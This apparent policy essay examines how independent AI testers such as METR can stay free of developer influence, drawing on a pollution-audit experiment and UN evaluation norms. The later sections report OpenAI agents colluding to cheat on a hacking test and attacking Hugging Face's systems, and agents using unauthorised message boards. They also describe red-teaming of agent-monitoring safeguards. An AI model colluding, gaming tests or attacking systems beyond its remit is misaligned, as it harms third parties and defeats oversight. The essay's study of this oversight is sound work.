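Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both groups, and these same firms reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The extra income alone probably didn't make auditors more careful either, since a firm could have spent it on better work in both groups.

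Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit, so plants apparently cleaned up where an honest report would have brought the heaviest penalties.

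Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so they can't separate the effects of these three changes. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at exactly that point. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it. They also followed the auditors for only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with auditors if the scheme had gone on longer.

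### How far does Gujarat resemble AI testing?

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors everywhere have poor incentives to tell the truth when the company they audit hires them, and they knew of no market that worked differently. They also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. I expect the effect in AI to have the same direction but a different size.

Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have sold invented readings for less than the cost of taking real ones. Nobody has shown anything similar among the main AI testers, and METR takes no fee that a developer could withhold. If AI testers are biased, the bias probably shows in what they leave out or how they word their findings. Because that problem is much smaller to begin with, a reform can't remove 80% of it.

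Backchecks work well for pollution because a second person can repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same pipe. Some AI tests can also be repeated, such as running a benchmark or trying a jailbreak. Repeating them is easier in one respect, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, whereas a developer can keep a frozen copy of a model for a second tester to use under identical conditions. But a second tester couldn't use this method to check METR's judgment that a model is unlikely to automate AI research, because there is no measurement to compare it with.

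Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, and more volunteered for the treatment group than the study could use. Random assignment makes sense when auditors are interchangeable, but AI testers mostly aren't. Apollo Research, for example, specialises in testing models for deception, so it would be a poor choice for a biosecurity test.

Most importantly, plants had to submit audits to a regulator that could shut them down. Even so, about 30% failed to submit one in each year of the experiment. A developer that has invited a tester voluntarily can cancel the test if it dislikes the assignment.

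The Gujarat experiment also can't show how much independence METR gains by refusing payment, because it changed both how auditors were paid and who chose them. METR takes no fee, but the developer still chooses whether to invite it. UN country offices get more favourable reports when they choose their own evaluators, so the fee may not have been the only source of bias in Gujarat.

### Four ways to loosen the tie

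The mildest remedy is disclosure. AEF-1 requires it, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it can't remove. Disclosure takes little effort, and the FrontierMath case shows why readers need it. It helps them discount a biased report, but it does little to help a tester write a better one. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the plants paid their auditors, but this didn't make the reports more honest. The regulator stopped taking them seriously, and its review of them became mostly a formality.

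Confidentiality also limits disclosure. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of secrecy, the lowest of which is public. There are good reasons to keep some of this private, such as a donor's wish for anonymity or talks about a future test, but readers have to trust METR to decide correctly which relationships count as conflicts.

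A slightly stronger rule bars any payment that depends on the result. SecureBio follows it, and Kalkar and colleagues want it to also bar paying testers more for finding more failures. The rule stops a developer from buying a clean report outright, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. Under the old system in Gujarat, an auditor known to be lenient could expect more work from the same plant and from others, and a fixed fee would not have changed that. The bonus in the second year shows that pay can safely depend on performance if someone independent of both sides measures accuracy and rewards it whatever the finding.

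Refusing developers' payment goes further, and METR has shown that this can work for a well-known tester. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It does seem unpredictable, since donors can lose interest. Whether it is too small is harder to judge after METR's recent fundraising, but a new tester without a reputation may have to take a developer's money or close. It also seems odd that charities should pay to test the products of some of the world's richest companies.

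A pooled fund would make developers pay for testing without letting them choose the testers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the testers and pay them. It would also rotate testers after a set period with the same company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

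Rotation is probably the weakest part of this plan. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, but the reports were still false because the next auditor also wanted to be hired. Rotation would also lose what testers have learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client, which seems a better fit for AI.

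Kalkar and colleagues would make the fund compulsory by law. One public or nonprofit body would decide which testers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor testers would help govern the administrator. Testers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to a tester because of a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but it couldn't choose its own. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developer nor the original tester could block a repeat. These repeat tests would serve much the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat.

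The main disagreement between these proposals is whether developers would keep paying voluntarily after a run of bad reports. Kalkar and colleagues see reason for doubt in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board for six years. It can't take that money back, but the Board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. A voluntary AI fund could have the same weakness, since a developer could let its contribution lapse during a bad year without leaving in protest.

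If a compulsory fund became testers' only source of income, a tester who fell out with its administrator could lose every client at once. The administrator would have less reason than a developer to want good news, but it might prefer cheap and uncontroversial work. Donations would still help testers survive outside the fund. The Gujarat experiment provides little guidance here because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not find out how plants would react to paying for auditors they hadn't chosen.

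Of the four remedies, a pooled fund comes closest to the UN's earmarked budget. Under both, the assessed organisation ultimately pays, but the people whose work is assessed can't withhold the money. A fund would most help commercial firms and testers that charge for their costs. METR already has its own money and would gain more from secure access. Until someone creates a fund, refusing payment is the better choice for testers that can afford it, and the others should at least publish their fees.

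### How much money would the UN benchmark provide?

UNEG's benchmark for evaluation is 0.5 to 3.0 per cent of an organisation's spending, which can give a rough idea of scale. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital expenditure of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, presumably per year. The table applies several percentages to a developer at each end of that range.

| Share of spending | Developer spending $19 billion | Developer spending $100 billion |
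|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Koivula and Tlaie's proposed contribution) | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| 0.3% (average for UN central evaluation offices in the 2014 study) | $57 million | $300 million |
| 0.5% (bottom of UNEG's range) | $95 million | $500 million |
| 3.0% (top of UNEG's range) | $570 million | $3 billion |

In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about 0.37% of the smaller developer's spending, a slightly larger share than the average UN central office received and a smaller one than UNEG recommends. But METR's work covers several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. If all four spent only $19 billion each, METR's $71 million would be about 0.09% of the total, and donors may intend the money to last several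 years.

This comparison is very loose. Capital expenditure goes mostly to data centres and equipment, and a developer that doubles its computing power doesn't need twice as many safety tests. Capital expenditure also excludes salaries and other running costs, which UNEG's benchmark includes. The spending figures date from 2025 and are probably too low by now. METR is only one of several testers, and its fundraising figures don't include the free tokens it receives.

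METR has asked for much less than the UN range would provide. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. This suggests that even the bottom of UNEG's range would be more than today's testers could spend well. A developer that spends $19 billion could easily afford that amount, but finding enough people to do the work would be much harder.

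### Would Norm 5 leave anyone to do the testing?

Applied to AI, Norm 5's bar on past and expected responsibility would stop an engineer from testing safeguards she had built at Anthropic. It would also stop a tester who had accepted a job on OpenAI's safeguards team from assessing those safeguards before she started. Few people would object to either restriction, but strict rules could leave nobody to do the testing because so few people are able to do it. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators they hire.

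Norm 5 is easier to meet than it looks, because it applies to the members of a team and not to the whole organisation. Some important tests need very few people. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's website lists more than two dozen technical staff. If a third of them had a conflict involving Anthropic, METR would still have about 16 people to choose from, which should usually be enough.

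A post that needs rare knowledge would be harder to fill, because most of the people who best know how to examine the internals of a closed frontier model learned to do so at a company that built one. They could serve as advisers, the role UNEG gives to experts with strong opinions. A former Anthropic engineer could explain to METR where to look, while someone else decides what the results mean.

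Norm 5 also needs some adjusting, because AI models build on earlier ones. Safeguard code that an engineer wrote for one model may still be in its successor two years later. It is usually clear who designed a UN programme and when it ended. For AI, it would be better to exclude people from testing a model for as long as their own work is still in use in it.

### Job offers and shares

A tester's prospective employer may influence her more than her previous one. Koivula and Tlaie warn about assessors who later take jobs at the companies they assessed. METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, which should make leaving less attractive. But a developer whose value is rising quickly can also offer shares that a nonprofit can't match.

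UNDP bars its evaluation director from returning to the organization, which is reasonable for one senior person who may be close to retirement. A lifelong ban on joining a developer would make testing jobs very unattractive to a 28-year-old researcher, who would probably go to work for one instead.

A cooling-off period of six months or a year is more realistic. It can require people hired from a developer to wait before testing their old employer's models, or require departing testers to wait before joining a developer they had tested. The wait for new hires is fairly easy to accommodate, since they can work on other companies' models in the meantime. It may also achieve more in AI than in the UN. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading labs, so after a year a former employee would be around six releases away from the last model they worked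 on.

A waiting period for people who leave is more costly, because someone has to pay them while they wait or good candidates will refuse the job. It also might not work, since a developer could informally promise someone a job and hire them a year later. I would start with a narrower rule, like the development banks' rule on job-seeking, which would require testers to withdraw from a company's evaluations as soon as they begin talking to it about a job. Testing organizations could also require six months' paid leave before joining the developer for the one or two people who lead an evaluation and have the final say on its wording.

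Shares are a simpler problem because they can be counted. Staff who come from a developer often hold shares in it that they can't sell for some time. Suppose a tester still holds $2 million of a developer's shares and thinks a damning report would lower their value by 2%. Publishing it would cost her $40,000. Many people would publish anyway, but readers shouldn't have to rely on that. Shares in a competitor could give her the opposite incentive.

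Kalkar and colleagues support a recusal rule, under which people must withdraw from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own its shares. This is a good general rule because the tester loses one person on one project. For lead evaluators, a ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would be better. Under recusal alone, a lead evaluator with shares in OpenAI would have to withdraw from OpenAI's tests but would still have a financial interest in criticising Anthropic. The ban would keep some former employees out of the top positions until they could sell their shares. This is a real loss because there are so few experts, but they could do most other work in the meantime.

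Recusal and bans work only if people declare what they own. Testers could ask staff for a yearly declaration and have someone outside the evaluation team check it.

### Shared circles and shared ideas

A rule about friendship is much harder to write. Kalkar and colleagues quote other researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often know the same people and have similar ideas about which risks matter. Norm 5 doesn't cover such entanglement, and a strict ban on social ties would exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject.

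The effect of these ties is unclear. A tester may be lenient about a friend's work. But many people enter this field because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may be harder on developers than an average expert would be. The more likely problem is that testers and developers overlook the same things. If both groups worry mainly about models that escape human control, they may pay too little attention to problems such as chatbots that give bad medical advice. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" for this reason, and want teams to include people with other skills and knowledge of the setting where people will use the model.

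They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic science. Laboratories can mix test samples with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work, so the examiner doesn't know which cases are real. AI testers could occasionally receive a model with a deliberately planted flaw. If a team repeatedly missed the same kind of flaw, this would reveal a blind spot without anyone having to investigate the team's friendships.

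Some testers also helped shape the policies they now assess. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and publicly promoted such policies in 2023. Most major developers have since adopted them. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses its own models and safeguards.

This wouldn't clearly break Norm 5. METR proposed a general approach, while Anthropic wrote its own policy and is responsible for it. UNEG's 2005 norms also left room for evaluators to advise on design. METR still criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026.

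However, METR was judging how well Anthropic had argued its case. METR would find it more awkward to judge whether policies of this kind reduce risk at all, because a negative answer would reflect badly on an idea it had spent years promoting. Researchers who had no part in designing these policies would be better placed to assess whether they work, while METR continues to check individual developers. Much of that assessment wouldn't require access to an unreleased model, so more people could do it.

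## Who decides what is published, and who must answer it?

A tester with secure access and no conflicts of interest can still achieve little if the developer controls its report. To prevent this, UN agencies let the head of evaluation publish without management's approval and require management to respond publicly to each recommendation. In 2026 the better-known AI testers gained much of this freedom to publish, but developers have accepted almost no comparable duty to respond.

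### Four developers, one public report

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit certain reports to the company for approval. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from public sources and the facts it was allowed to disclose, and no company had the right to approve that report.

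METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication, as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR therefore kept control of its argument, although the companies controlled the confidential evidence about themselves.

The companies could also have METR remove or anonymise any confidential detail. METR disclosed these cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It removed some details that supported its main claims and did not tell readers.

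A bigger weakness was that a company could silently leave the exercise at any point before it approved its first confidential fact for publication. METR had written the private reports by then, so a company could apparently have read what METR thought of it and dropped out without the public knowing. A UN country office can't withdraw from an evaluation because it dislikes the draft. METR could close this gap by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to take part. For a first attempt involving four competitors, allowing silent exits may have been a reasonable concession.

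METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected the work. It rarely pushed back on redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but a tester who requires stronger evidence for criticism than for praise will produce a report that is too favorable, even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

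### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the quality of the report's argument and the redactions Anthropic made for the public version.

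The arrangement had a partial precedent in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who sees both can check whether the public text would mislead someone who doesn't know what is missing. Readers can't check this themselves, so it is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can do for them.

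METR received one version of the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February and another on 3 March. It published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews, and recommended the earlier review to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions.

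Publishing both reviews prevents a common problem with review before publication. If a developer fixes a bad argument after reading the criticism, and the reviewer then publishes only a review of the improved text, readers never learn how weak the developer's own reasoning was. That matters because the developer will use the same staff and methods to assess its next model.

In May, METR (2026) used the same procedure to review the automated research section of another Anthropic risk report. It again published an original and an updated review and pointed readers to the original. Even with Anthropic's planned changes, METR still found in the updated review that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR was able to publish that finding twice, which is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't vetoing criticism in these reviews.

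Revising a report is a poor way to answer a reviewer. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. To find out what Anthropic did about it, a reader would have to compare two versions of a long report and guess which comment led to each change. In a UN-style management response, Anthropic would answer the recommendation directly.

### The dispute over publication rights

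In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

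According to these sources, the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having the company's staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

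Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new organisations, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

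The anonymous sources may have had their own interests in the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their story. Its exception for new evaluators is hard to justify. A newcomer will probably make more mistakes about Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic could deal with those by commenting on a draft, as UN managers do, without having the power to block the report. Anthropic's approval right is also likely to do the most damage with new evaluators, who are the least able to resist pressure because they have no reputation and perhaps no other clients.

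OpenAI's position is better, but even a small cut can matter a lot. If a tester writes that a safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attempts, OpenAI could remove the most important fact in the report by deleting a few words.

A developer's comments can also change a report. In August 2026, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. The investigators said they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified.

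The changes may well have made the report fairer and easier to read. But protecting trade secrets doesn't require changes to emphasis and tone, and this kind of rewording is what the clients of Swiss evaluators most often asked for. Testers could borrow the UN idea of an audit trail for comments and let an outside reviewer see it if somebody later questions the report.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have employee-like access for new risk assessments and that METR would publish the results. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms in Ukrainian. They are better than those in the earlier cases. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details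 of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

### Redaction and suppression

Some information should stay out of a public report, whatever it implies about the developer. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators withhold test questions on how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and part of any test set that developers might otherwise use in training.

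A tester can withhold such material and still report the result. For example, it can delete the prompt that defeated a safeguard but report that the prompt worked in 12 of 40 attempts. The AAIMES Network suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples, so that readers can judge the test without seeing the real questions.

A developer's redaction can be judged by whether the developer would have removed the same information if the finding had been favourable. A company that always withholds the size of its training runs is probably protecting a trade secret, but one that publishes its safeguard's success rate when it is 98% and calls it confidential when it is 70% is suppressing a bad result.

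Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings than weapons information is, because the evidence for a finding is sometimes itself a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. This happened when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To judge that risk, METR needed to know how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how it was doing so, which competitors would also want to know.

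METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. The table had limits, since some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

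Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and its redactions did not stop METR from publishing its doubts about the company's early warning threshold on the same day. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Because outside experts cannot now examine that evidence, the public can read METR's judgment but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

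Confidentiality doesn't explain every difference between what a company knows and what it publishes. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

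"Roughly two" would have revealed little more to a competitor than "not yet by a factor of 2" did. Anthropic's wording was defensible as a summary of its central estimate, but it made readers too confident about which side of the threshold the company was on. Readers learned this only because an outsider had seen the private text and could write about it.

### Exceptions agreed beforehand, or cuts explained afterwards?

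UNEG guards against convenient secrecy by having the governing body agree in advance on what evaluators may withhold. AI testers have mostly relied on a statement, made after the redactions, about whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Readers can learn from this how much the redactions matter, but it doesn't limit what can be redacted.

Limits on what can be cut and a tester's statement about the cuts are each insufficient alone. A determined lawyer could justify many cuts under a category as narrow-sounding as "model architecture". A statement afterwards can't restore the missing evidence, and it depends on a tester who may want to be invited back. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR itself decided which cuts were important enough to mention.

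The October terms between Anthropic and METR combine both practices and also let METR object publicly to an unjustified redaction. However, they don't seem to have governed the assessment METR published on 5 November, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The narrower terms may apply only to later work. If so, the next few reports will show whether they make a difference.

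UN member states approve the exceptions to disclosure, and they are one step removed from the managers under evaluation. In AI testing, the developer negotiates the exceptions to disclosure about itself with a tester that wants access. If testers and developers wrote a standard list together and opened it to public comment, the exceptions would be harder to adjust to suit a particular case.

Testers could also publish a short log of redactions, which would take an hour or two to write. For each cut, the log would give the category of reason given, the part of the report affected, and whether the tester agreed. A reader who saw that the developer had cited trade secrets for nine of the ten cuts in a section on weak safeguards would at least know what to ask about.

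### Who has to reply?

No AI testing standard so far obliges a developer to answer a tester's recommendations. AEF-1's five provisions cover the conditions under which testers work and what they disclose, and none requires a reply. The procedure for the Frontier Risk Report let companies comment on a draft but did not require them to respond in public. Anthropic revised its own report during the Opus 4.6 review, though it was not required to. Developers also describe outside tests in their system cards, but they can choose which findings to discuss.

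*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to fill this gap. The proposals are meant for evaluators who work inside a company, but most would also suit ordinary pre-release testing.

One proposal would have each developer make a senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. This would cost little and would stop recommendations from getting lost between departments. But that employee works for the chief executive, who wants to launch the model, and may have approved the safeguard that the tester has just broken. The appointment also does little for the public unless the employee has to explain the company's decisions to people outside it.

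The developer would also publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and report periodically on its progress. This proposal comes closest to the UN's management response. It should also require reasons for each rejection, as UNEG does, because a company that only has to list the recommendations it accepts can leave out the inconvenient ones. A developer may have good reason to reject a recommendation, for example because the tester misunderstood the system or the fix might create a worse problem. Publishing the reasons lets other experts judge them.

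Someone also needs to check whether developers keep their promises. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. A tester could then report in June that the company had promised in March to retest its filters and still hadn't done so. UNDP's evaluation office does much the same when it reviews management's progress reports. AI testers would need continuing access to do this, since someone who leaves after ten days can't tell whether the company did what it promised.

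### Taking a finding higher

If the senior employee fails to resolve a serious concern, Charnock and colleagues propose taking it to the board of directors or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can overrule a chief executive, at least on paper, and might hear about a problem the product team would prefer to keep quiet. A director who receives a written warning also has a strong personal reason to act on it, because ignoring it would look terrible after an accident.

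A company's board is still a weaker audience than a UN governing body. Member states pay for a UN programme and don't make money from it, whereas directors oversee a business that earns more if the model launches on time. Directors may also know too little about AI to judge a technical dispute between the tester and the company's scientists.

The rules should let the tester contact the board directly. If every warning has to pass through the senior safety employee, that person can delay it or turn it into a reassuring summary. UNEG's reporting line is meant to prevent this problem. The board should also record its decision and report it to the tester. Charnock and colleagues would eventually have particularly serious concerns go to a government body when everything else has failed, but that requires an authority able to act.

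Tiered reports would also help keep sensitive details secret. The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and independent oversight bodies, and the developer. A test of a model's biological knowledge might produce a public report with the overall result, a confidential report for officials with details of the method, and a full list of vulnerabilities for the developer to fix.

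The middle tier would be valuable because Anthropic's reason for its November redactions doesn't apply to a government department. Information that could speed up a rival developer has to stay out of the public report, but officials could read the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would give readers a second opinion, which they currently lack.

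Giving officials a fuller, confidential version risks shrinking the public report. A developer could argue that the public does not need a result because officials have already seen it, and officials might be too busy to read the report or too friendly with the company to object. The public version should therefore contain every main finding, favourable or not, and list the subjects that only the confidential version covers. More readers also make a leak more likely, so testers would have to limit the confidential version to people who need it.

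### Can a finding still stop a launch?

Reporting procedures matter less if the developer has already chosen a launch date. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic had released the model, and would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been out for weeks without major incidents. A tester who had to give an opinion before release could not have used that evidence. METR's review could influence Anthropic's later safeguards and models, but not the original decision to launch.

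Some findings arrive early enough for the developer to act on them. UK AISI's jailbreak gave OpenAI a specific weakness to fix in GPT-5.5, and METR formed its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the launch. Whether a finding changes anything probably depends a lot on how long the fix takes.

Suppose a tester reports a week before launch. If the tester has found a jailbreak that a new filter could block in three days, the developer can fix it and keep the date. If the tester has found that the model deceives its users, and correcting this would take two months of further training, the developer has to choose between a long delay and releasing a model with a known fault. By then it may have briefed customers and reserved computing capacity, and a competitor may be about to release its own model, so the developer may refuse a delay it would have accepted earlier.

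It would help if the developer published, before testing starts, a short list of findings that would delay a launch, such as any universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons. If a tester found one, the developer would wait until it had fixed the problem and the tester had tested again. The developer could still break its promise, but it would have to do so openly. The list should also cover what happens after an inconclusive test, because otherwise the developer may treat it as a pass.

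Not every danger fits on such a list, and a developer might choose conditions that it expects to meet easily. For other serious findings, the developer could at least write its response before the launch and publish it with the system card. A page or two would often be enough. An executive who had to sign a statement that the company knew about a problem and released the model anyway would think harder about the release than one whose reply was due three months later.

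A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still act on a finding after launch by adding a filter, restricting who uses the model or withdrawing it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so a serious finding about such a model has to arrive before release.

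## Can evaluators who work inside a developer be independent?

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its building. They might find a serious flaw months earlier than a tester who reports it a week before launch, when it may be too late to change much. This arrangement resembles UN evaluation more than ordinary pre-release testing does, because the evaluators work inside the institution but don't report to the managers whose work they review.

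Embedded testers resemble UN evaluators more in where they work than in what protects them. A UN evaluation office is a permanent part of its agency, whereas an embedded tester is a visitor. Embedding also has a somewhat different scope from pre-release testing. Charnock and colleagues, who give the fullest account of how embedding could work, focus on how a developer trains its models and uses them internally. They leave out tests of a finished model before release because those typically need only remote access.

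### Three weeks at Anthropic

In the first case, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and commented on the work, according to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, which relays METR's account. Anthropic has since patched some of the vulnerabilities he found.

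Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, while some of Rein's colleagues at METR received a redacted version, so the company knew more about the findings than those colleagues did.

METR and Anthropic planned a second visit only tentatively. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR's public account describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Anthropic did fix at least one problem within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

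### Six days at OpenAI

The second case was the investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a hacking test. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked together to cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

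OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though the company provided extra data several times when they asked.

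The scope was much narrower than the access, so the investigators could examine the agents' actions in great detail but could hardly examine the company's. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to questions that METR had published a day earlier. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well its own inquiry had gone, whether its planned fixes were adequate or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier episodes in which agents had used unauthorised message boards during training, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

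The evaluators also depended on OpenAI for their main tool. There were too many long transcripts to read in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's model processing its transcripts.

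OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

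### The promises of September 2026

Both visits ended when the work was finished. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as an ongoing arrangement. They add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, which does not commit either company to anything.

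By 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

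Less has happened at OpenAI. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the company's agent monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results on 22 October. The test improved on the July investigation by examining a safeguard. But like that investigation, it was temporary, and METR mentions no standing team at OpenAI in its list of updates up to early November.

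### What a desk in the building adds

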